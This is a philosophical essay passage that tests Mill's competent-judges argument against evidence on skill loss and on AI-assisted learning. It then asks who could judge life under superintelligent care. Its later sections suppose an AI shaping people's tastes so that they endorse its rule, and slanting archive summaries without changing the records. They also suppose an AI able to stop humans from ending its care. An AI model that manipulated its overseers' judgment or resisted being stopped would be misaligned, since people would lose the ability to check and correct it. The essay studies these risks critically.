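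Mill said that a person could be happy without being content, and these readers evidently agree. But their answers do not support his explanation, because they seem to have judged John by his pleasant feelings and not by the dignity of physics. They would presumably have rated him just as happy if he had spent the four years failing at a simple game such as push-pin. Many readers also had trouble separating feeling good from being satisfied. When they read that John felt good but was dissatisfied, 32 per cent still answered that he was satisfied with his life. The main result held when Reuter and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed such a check. However, a study of how people use the word "happy" cannot settle which life is better.

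### One kind of pleasure in the brain

Brain imaging might seem able to test Mill's claim that the higher pleasures are better as pleasures. In a 2015 review, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach pointed to evidence that food, sex, addictive drugs, friends, music and art can all produce strikingly similar activity in an overlapping set of brain regions, as if the brain valued them in a common currency. We might expect different activity if the pleasantness of music were a different feeling from the pleasantness of lemonade. An animal that has to choose between feeding itself and looking after its young needs some way to compare the two, and evolution tends to adapt existing mechanisms instead of building new ones.

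Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that the melodies of Weber's opera *Oberon* gave him extreme pleasure during the years of his crisis. The simplest interpretation of the imaging results is that he enjoyed *Oberon* in the same way he might have enjoyed a cold drink, even though the two experiences are otherwise very different. The two pleasures would then differ only in amount, as Sidgwick thought.

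Imaging cannot establish this yet, because activity in the same regions does not prove that two feelings are the same, and pleasure might feel different when it accompanies thought. People are also not very good at describing their own feelings, so asking them may not settle the matter. Even if scientists did find separate mechanisms for music and lemonade, this would show only that the two please us differently, not that music pleases us better. The results are a problem for anyone who thinks there are two kinds of pleasant feeling, but not for Brink, who takes the higher pleasures to be activities.

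Nobody seems to have surveyed a large group of people who have lived both a more active life and a pleasant but less active one, and who can still enjoy both. There is fair evidence that people enjoy using their skills on something difficult, and that most would refuse, at least when asked directly, to exchange their lives for artificial bliss. There is very little evidence that well-informed people prefer the more active life, and the workers who wished they were at leisure are mild evidence against it.

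### French, flying and colonoscopy

There is more evidence on whether unused abilities fade. In *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school or college up to fifty years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined steeply for the first three to six years, but what was left then stayed almost unchanged for up to thirty years. People who had learned more also kept more.

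Bahrick compared people whose lessons had ended at different times instead of following the same people for decades, so generational differences may have affected the results. He also tested vocabulary, grammar and reading, which are only part of what a translator needs. Still, the results suggest that "tender plant" is a poor description of a well-learned language. After twenty years of translating, Ruth probably still has most of her French and could recover much of the rest.

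Abilities that depend on continuous attention may be less durable. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much the automation did for them. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The group was small, and nobody had measured how well these pilots did these tasks earlier in their careers. But if the result is general, it matters to Mill's argument, because the higher faculties he describes involve judgement more than manual skill.

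A recent study of doctors provides a more direct test. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

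Each of the nineteen doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, so it seems unlikely that they forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for the machine to point one out. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that doctors who rely on such tools can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without them. The researchers did not measure motivation, however.

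*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, mentions other possible explanations, including seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients. It found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI. But a smaller study suggests a different effect on beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later did better when working independently. AI may teach beginners what to look for, even if it makes experts less attentive.

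### Learning and writing with AI

People can also fail to acquire an ability because something else exercises it for them. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. After the first session, fifteen of the eighteen ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of eighteen in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. This is good evidence that they were less engaged in writing the essays, but not that they had lost any ability to write. Only eighteen people returned for the final session, in which the researchers switched who had help, so the study provides little evidence about lasting effects.

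Randomised trials of AI tutors have had opposite results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress, and would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The stronger students gained most. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues studied courses by 30 instructors at an American university. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a middling student to about the 36th percentile.

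The trials differed in the age of the students, the tutor and the country, among other things, so we can't tell from these two results alone why one helped and the other did harm. One plausible explanation is that the teachers in Sierra Leone kept their students working at the problems, while university students could more easily let the tutor do the work.

An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and students with the hints did 127 per cent better.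 Then everyone took an exam without help. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse, and those who had received hints did about the same.

The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Those who had received hints thought they had done better in the exam than the others, but they had not. This fits Mill's suspicion that people can fall behind without realising it. It also makes it risky to ask someone whether she is still qualified to judge, since she may sincerely but wrongly report that her abilities are intact. However, these students had failed to learn something over a few lessons, which is different from slowly losing an ability they once had. People may notice that kind of loss, as a translator usually does when she cannot recall a French word.

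### Losing a skill and losing the taste for it

Nearly all of this evidence is about what people can do, but Mill's test requires judges who can enjoy both of the pleasures they compare. People can keep one of these abilities after losing the other. A retired violinist with stiff fingers may still love the quartets she can no longer play, and an accountant may add up columns perfectly for thirty years after he lost interest in the work. During his crisis, Mill kept his skills but stopped taking pleasure in things.

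The two losses are connected when enjoyment depends on skill. Ruth may still love fiction, but if she now has to look up a word in every line of a French novel, she probably won't enjoy it. But then practice should bring the pleasure back. Mill needs the stronger claim that disuse can destroy the capacity for enjoyment itself, so that the person would feel no pleasure even if her skill returned. Findings that doctors detect fewer adenomas or that people remember fewer Spanish words are not evidence for that claim.

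In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring enjoyment. In four online experiments with 3,562 people, some participants did one task with AI and then a different task alone. Their work was better with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the second task. During that task, they also reported less interest and more boredom than people who had worked alone throughout.

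This suggests that help can reduce the pleasure of unaided work even when a person has had no time to lose her skill. But the effect appeared within a single session, and may be only a temporary contrast between working with help and working without it. To support Mill, it would have to persist after weeks of working alone, and Mill's own recovery is a reason not to assume that it would.

Mill's claim that unused abilities fade therefore has good support for skills, though the rate varies greatly and well-learned knowledge can last for decades. The support is very weak for the claim that people also lose the capacity to enjoy using those skills, which Mill needs in order to exclude Ruth from the panel. Clara could begin to test this in Ruth's case by giving her a Flaubert novel in English. If Ruth enjoys it, she has mainly lost her French. If it bores her too, she may have lost her taste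 for such novels, or she may only be out of practice at reading anything difficult, and it would take a few more books to tell.

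## Whether people raised under superintelligent care could judge

Clara can try the Flaubert novel on Ruth because she still reads French herself and remembers what Ruth used to enjoy. If everyone had retired as Ruth did, nobody could run the test. This might happen under superintelligent care, in which a benevolent AI far more capable than people meets their needs and makes their unaided effort unnecessary. People raised under such care might well say they preferred it, but we would have to ask whether any of them were competent to compare it with anything else.

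### A solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and then live in a "solved world", where nothing practical depends on human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it a relatively superficial problem. Under "deep redundancy", people no longer need to make an effort even to improve themselves. Tiny robots would keep a person fit while she slept, and changes to her brain would give her new knowledge and skills without study.

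Much of this care would be a great relief. The Slow Panic's *The Solved World*, an essay critical of such care, begins with its benefits. In the world it describes, parents no longer lose children to illnesses that doctors could have treated in time, and diabetics no longer spend every day calculating carbohydrates and insulin.

Suppose Clara's great-niece Nina is born fifteen years after care begins. An AI cures her infections before she notices them. It can translate any novel in a second, and better than Clara could, so nobody is waiting for Nina to translate one. If Nina wants to read Flaubert in French, the AI can teach her over several years or, if Bostrom is right about brain editing, give her the language overnight.

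Nina could still keep busy. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities such as earning the rent to an insect's exoskeleton, because they give human lives their shape. Without them, people could create "artificial purpose" by choosing a goal and restricting the means, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. According to The Independent, he also suggests making a present by hand for someone you love. Agatonović (2025) warns that a future full of autonomous machines raises new problems, since work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation.

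Nina's generation could therefore be asked to make two different comparisons. The first is between an active life and an idle life, both lived under care, and the bridge argument depends only on this one. The second is between life under care and life without it, and whether the AI has ruled well depends on this comparison. People who can make the first comparison may be unable to make the second.

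### Adults who remember life before

People who grew up before care began would at first be the best judges available. Suppose that competence requires twenty adult years without care, that adulthood begins at eighteen, and that everyone dies at ninety. The youngest judges are then thirty-eight when care begins, and the last of them dies fifty-two years later. They would also need some years of care, say ten, for the novelty to wear off. A panel of these people could therefore sit from year 10 to year 52, when Nina would be thirty-seven.

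The judges would be in a minority long before that. If the same number of people are born every year, they make up 72 per cent of adults when care begins and less than half after year 16. By year 40 they make up 17 per cent, and the youngest is seventy-eight.

Superintelligent medicine would probably lengthen lives. If people die at age *L*, the last judge dies in year *L* − 38, which is year 82 if people live to 120, year 112 if they live to 150 and year 962 if they live to 1,000. If nobody died, there would always be judges. If people lived to 150, the judges would still make up 42 per cent of adults in year 52.

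However, a judge can stop being competent while she is still alive. Mill's judges must be able to enjoy both lives when they compare them, and a judge in year 112 would be recalling a way of life that ended more than a century earlier and might no longer be able to enjoy it. Arena's *a solved world* adds that any humans who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to. If Clara let the AI edit her memory or moods, living to 1,000 would not keep her competent. Longer lives would help only if some people kept up their old pursuits, and those people would mostly be the ones who preferred them. As with the hundred translators on leave, someone would have to question everybody early, before those who gave up their pursuits lost their taste for effort.

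The judges' memories would also mix the effects of care with other changes in their lives. Bostrom, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, suggests that adults who long for childhood may miss being looked after, or miss parents who are now dying. Similarly, a man of eighty who longs for the days before care may really miss being thirty, and a woman who is glad that care came may mainly be glad that her daughter survived leukaemia. The Slow Panic distinguishes relieving people's suffering from managing their whole lives. These judges would have received both at once, so their gratitude for the medicine would not show that they liked having nothing left to do.

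### Records left by the dead

After the last of these people died, their diaries, letters and novels would remain. Clara might leave forty years of notebooks in which she complains about publishers and delights in a good sentence. Nina could learn a lot from them, much as Gibbs thought Socrates could learn about a sensual life from knowing Alcibiades. But anything Clara wrote before care began fails Mill's first condition, because she knew only one of the two lives at the time. Also, people who keep notebooks probably enjoy using words more than most.

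Interviewers could leave Nina a better record by questioning everyone who remembered life before care, first in year 10 and then every ten years. These people would have known both lives, and their verdicts would still be evidence after they died. But they could not judge changes made after their deaths. If the AI began to edit people's tastes in year 150, testimony about care in year 30 would not show whether the change was an improvement.

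Nina would also probably rely on the AI to find and summarise the records. If it kept choosing the entries about Clara's bad back, it could give her a false picture without altering the records. Paper copies would offer some protection if a few people could still work through them without the AI.

### Long periods without help

The AI could instead withdraw its help for a while from people who want to know what they are missing. According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse could really die. The reviewer asks what should happen if the climber changes her mind as she lies dying, and suggests that people might agree on a safe word beforehand. The reviewer also wonders whether people tired of bliss could join something like an Amish farming community and go hungry if the corn failed.

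Suppose a hundred volunteers of Nina's age learn French. Half, chosen by lot, spend five years translating without AI and then five years at ease, while the other half do the same in reverse order. At the end, each says which life she prefers. This would meet Mill's conditions much better than rumspringa does, because the volunteers learn the necessary skills first and can come home at any time without losing their families.

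If volunteers are free to come home, the result depends on how we count those who leave. Suppose that forty of a hundred volunteers give up translating within a year, and that forty-five of the sixty who finish prefer it to a life of ease. The active life wins with 75 per cent if only the finishers count, but loses with 45 per cent if we count everyone who left as preferring ease. Leaving them out favours people who liked the work, while counting them includes people who may have given up just before it became enjoyable. Someone has to choose between these rules, ideally before seeing the results.

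Effort might also be duller than it used to be. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical world where people fully understand genes and training, and a computer can show each weightlifter exactly how much she will lift in two years. Nina may similarly find it hard to care about a translation she knows the AI could immediately improve. If so, she would underestimate how much Clara enjoyed translating when nothing could do it better.

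Mill's test discounts preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation, so it would exclude some of the keenest volunteers. Bostrom, looking for purposes that machines cannot take over, suggests that people might carry out the wishes of dead ancestors. In a more contrived example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Someone who climbs to spare a friend misery, or who translates because her grandmother would have wanted her to, acts partly from duty, so her choice shows little about which life she would enjoy more.

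Even so, volunteers like these are the best judges of whether an active life is better than an idle one, because new people can join them in any century. They are much worse judges of care itself, because they have not lived in a world where people depend on one another's work. A volunteer who breaks her leg in the zone may have to set it herself, but her family at home will never go short because of it.

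### Judges computed by the AI

An AI might try to do without living judges by calculating what people would say if they were competent. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his definition, quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a powerful AI would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be, but only where those wishes agree.

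Suppose a woman reaches for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. The AI builds a model of how she makes decisions, replaces the belief that the glass holds water with its own belief that it holds bleach, and runs the model again. This time, the simulated woman leaves the glass alone. For harder questions, the AI also simulates her learning more about herself and considering more arguments. The result for one person is her "Personal CEV", which crazy88 and a co-author proposed to estimate with a parliament of possible selves.

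For Nina, much depends on when the AI extrapolates people's wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* refers to what "currently existing humans" would want. If the AI extrapolates as care begins, it starts from people like Clara, who know what life without care is like. This was the original plan, in which the AI would extrapolate once and then act on the result. But Nina would then live by the extrapolated wishes of people who never met her. If the AI extrapolates again in year 100, it starts from people whose minds were shaped by care.

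*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives an example of how much starting points can differ. A hunter-gatherer cares about hunting and wants to become chief, while a modern computer scientist may care about how a randomly arranged board in a mathematical game will develop. Extrapolating from Nina might still lead to the same result as extrapolating from Clara, in which case the date would not matter. But the AI could find this out only by extrapolating from both, which would require detailed knowledge of Clara's generation.

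The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that more information alone would make an idealised judge trustworthy. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This idealised self wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that carry out a computation he cannot explain to the real Carlsmith, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith wonders how he could tell whether his idealised self has understood something precious or gone badly wrong.

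Carlsmith raises the same doubt about experiences. A novel with no false statements in it might turn a generous reader into an egoist, and time in a machine that produces bliss might convince her that nothing else matters as much. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people who look down on a life of pleasure might easily change their minds if they sampled the pleasures of the future. This is Mill's kind of argument, used in favour of bliss. On Carlsmith's view, we would still have to ask whether the people who changed their minds had learned something or become addicted. An AI computing Nina's ideal self has to decide whether that self should read the novel and enter the machine, and in what order.

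Nina could try to settle this by choosing the procedure herself. But if the AI follows her present ideas about how to reflect, it cannot correct any mistakes in them. If it follows the ideas she would have after ideal reflection, it must already know which kind of reflection is ideal. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to choose one by voting under the best system. He concludes that idealised selves can be good advisers, but a person still has to choose which of them to trust. If he is right, computed judges cannot fully replace a competent Nina, because she needs practice in weighing advice before she can use theirs well.

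Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* shows how strange the advice might become. He imagines humans who serve ants and have a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the council decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. Nobody can explain this to an ant, and Conitzer doubts it even makes sense to ask what ants would want about such things.

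Nina is much closer to her informed self than an ant is to a physicist, at least in judging whether she would enjoy French. She can also learn French and see whether the AI predicted her reaction correctly. If its predictions about lives she can try keep turning out to be correct, she has some reason to trust its predictions about lives she cannot try, but that reason weakens as those lives become stranger to her.

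### The AI as judge

The AI might offer to compare the two lives. Nobody knows whether an AI can enjoy anything, and if it cannot, it fails Mill's first condition. If it can, translating a novel in a second is probably very different for it from what a person experiences when struggling with one for a year. An AI would also have trouble appreciating Ruth's baths if it never gets tired.

The AI could still report other people's experiences very well. A dentist who has never had toothache can learn from patients which of two pains is worse, and an AI with records of billions of lives might predict better than Nina whether she would enjoy a year of French. But Mill would trust the dentist only because the patients had felt both pains, and the AI's opinion about the two lives is only as good as the reports it draws on. If nobody has tried the active life for two hundred years, it must rely on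 old reports from people who lived in different conditions.

Clark's account of the judges would give the AI a larger role. If good judges are those who can detect what makes a poem better than a game, an AI might detect it more reliably than any human reader. But Mill could not accept its findings as a verdict, because he relies on what judges enjoy and prefer. The AI would also be judging its own governance. Its benevolence might keep it from lying about the results, but it could still be wrong.

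### A ruler that forms its own judges

The AI may influence whichever panel we choose. It can teach the volunteers, maintain the archives and compute the idealised selves. If Nina then says that life under care is better, the AI has shaped the person whose judgment is used to justify its rule. This objection has three steps.

1. Nina's preference for care is evidence that care is better only if she would have been less likely to prefer it had it been worse.
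2. An AI that raised her to be content would have made her prefer it either way.
3. So if the AI raised her like this, her preference is not evidence that care is better.

Hauskeller accused Mill of circularity because Mill seemed to select judges by their verdict. Under superintelligent care, the ruler produces judges who will give the verdict, and they may meet every condition that Mill could check.

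Some invented probabilities illustrate how much a panel's upbringing matters. Suppose that we start out 50 per cent confident that care is better, and that the panel has a 95 per cent chance of endorsing care if it is. If its members grew up free to judge, they might have only a 30 per cent chance of endorsing care that is worse, and their endorsement would raise our confidence to 76 per cent. If they were raised to be content, the 30 per cent might become 90, and their endorsement would raise our confidence only to 51 per cent. Their rejection would be stronger evidence, since it would lower our confidence to 33 per cent.

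This could happen without the AI deceiving anyone. Good parents teach their children to enjoy what is available, and an AI whose designers measured its success by people's satisfaction would have a reason to raise people who are easily satisfied. Unlike the men in *The Subjection of Women*, a benevolent AI might gain nothing from shaping people's characters. But if its care covered the whole world, it could close off alternatives more completely than those men did, because nobody would have neighbours who lived differently.

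A defender of care can reply that parents and schools form everyone's tastes. Carlsmith observes that people become attached to whichever home town and family they happen to have, and few would give up these attachments if they learned that they would have loved another town as much. So a person's testimony is not discredited merely because others formed her tastes. Testimony from people raised under superintelligent care is more doubtful, because a single ruler might form everyone's tastes and also control the evidence they would need to criticise it. An AI that taught criticism and left some communities outside its care would give people like Nina the advantages that helped Mill to judge his own upbringing.

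### Better placed than Mill's contemporaries

With those advantages, Nina might judge better than anyone Mill could have consulted. Few Victorians could compare mill work with reading Plato, because mill hands lacked the time and schooling to find out whether they would enjoy Plato, and most of his readers had never worked in a mill. Nina can spend five years on each way of life and repeat the comparison at sixty. She has no rent to pay and can stop whenever she likes, so neither necessity nor resentment at having to work would distort her choice. She also has the security that Nussbaum asks for.

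This is a strong case, but it describes what people under care could do, and they may not do it. French is enjoyable only after long and sometimes dull study, and Nina has a pleasant alternative every evening. A billion people might be free to try unaided effort, while hardly any keep at it long enough to like it. Those who never try have an opportunity that the mill hand lacked, but they are no better qualified than he was to say whether they would enjoy Plato.

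Brain editing would not remove the obstacle. The AI could give Nina a taste for French novels along with the language, but it would then be choosing how much she enjoys each life. If it sets her enjoyment of French at 8 and her enjoyment of baths at 6, she will prefer French, and if it reverses the numbers, she will prefer baths. Her verdict would show only which settings the AI had used. Ordinary lessons also shape what a pupil enjoys, but her teacher cannot choose in advance exactly how much she will enjoy it.

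### Keeping judges so that people can check the ruler

A benevolent AI would have a reason to keep some people competent to judge between pleasures, because it would need to know how to help people. If Mill is even roughly right, the preferences of people who know the alternatives are evidence about what makes lives go well. Without such people, the AI could still predict what they would prefer, but it would have no way to find out that a prediction was wrong.

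People would also have a reason to want this. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) says that if artificial general intelligence is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. Those alive when care begins can decide from their own experience of life without it. If their descendants want to reconsider 100 years later, they will need judges of their own.

The AI might not need many competent judges to check its general policy. To estimate the share of informed people who prefer the active life to within three percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it would need about 1,070 judges who resembled everyone else. A world of billions could surely find that many volunteers. So the need for this check gives the AI a reason to preserve competence in a tiny part of the population and to leave everyone else as they are.

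The number rises if people's tastes differ widely, because a majority of 1,070 strangers cannot tell Nina whether she would side with them or, like David, with the minority. The surest way for her to find out is to get to know both lives herself. The AI would then have reason to offer everyone the lessons and the time, although a small panel would be enough to decide the general policy.

The Slow Panic doubts that people could set sensible limits to a superintelligence, because they would have to know better than it does what human flourishing requires. They would need to know less to check its policy. A judge only has to say honestly how the two lives compared, just as a patient can report that a treatment hurts without knowing any medicine. The AI might explain her answer away, as Mill did with people who sank into indolence. To prevent this, the judges and the AI would have to agree in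 advance who qualifies as a judge and what result would count against the policy.

### Arranged difficulty as an enclosure

The Slow Panic also objects to preserving difficulty at all. If a superintelligence decides which kinds of effort to leave to people, and how hard they should be, then these are only "managed spaces within a managed world". The essay calls them enclosures, however large and comfortable. By this standard, Nina's five years of translating are part of the care she is supposed to compare them with.

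She may still be able to compare an active life with an idle one, even if an AI arranged the difficulties she faced. Teachers arrange difficulties for their pupils, and the pupils still learn algebra. The French subjunctive is just as hard when an AI sets the exercise. The Slow Panic itself allows that a person might feel no difference between living her own life and receiving a convincing version of it. Mill's judges report which life they enjoy more, so a difference that nobody could feel would not change their report.

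The objection is much stronger against Nina as a judge of care itself, because she has always lived where someone more capable had decided which mistakes to allow. A prince who spends a year as a farmhand similarly learns what hoeing is like, but not what it is like to have no palace to go back to. People could make the enclosure less confining by designing it themselves and refusing any rescue. But as long as the AI could close it at any time, they would not know what it is like to live without a guardian.

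### Friendly masters

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has an argument against superintelligent care that would apply even if Nina were a perfect judge. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people are lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow thinks this would be disastrous however kind the computers were. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests and opinions, even if it never does interfere. A dog whose kind owner lets it roam the house can do so only as long as the owner allows it.

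Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would be a dictator, though a benevolent one. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if people can challenge its use and stop it when they are not convinced. The literature on superintelligence generally assumes that such an AI could defeat any attempt to stop it. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people would not satisfy him, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He would accept only an AI that was unable to act against human interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He admits that a ruler certain never to turn against its subjects tests the limits of his ideas about freedom.

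Sparrow's argument does not depend on Mill's test, because domination is a matter of who has power over whom. The AI would have just as much power if every competent judge preferred life under its care, so no evidence about how people fare under a superintelligence could refute the argument. Such evidence does bear on Mill's complaint about the good despot. He thought despotism would make people passive, and evidence that it left them active and thoughtful would count against him.

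A welfarist may ask why domination matters if it makes nobody's life worse. Sparrow could answer that domination is bad in itself, which a welfarist must deny. Or he could say that it makes Nina's life worse whether or not she minds, which would put freedom on an objective list of things that are good for people. Neither answer relies on what judges prefer. But Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. To recognise those circumstances, they would have to weigh their freedom against the benefits of care, and people who had lived both with and without a guardian could help them weigh the two.

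Keeping such people as advisers to the AI would not make anyone less dominated, since the AI could ignore their advice. They would need the power to end its care if they decided against it, and on Sparrow's assumptions a superintelligence could stop them from using that power.
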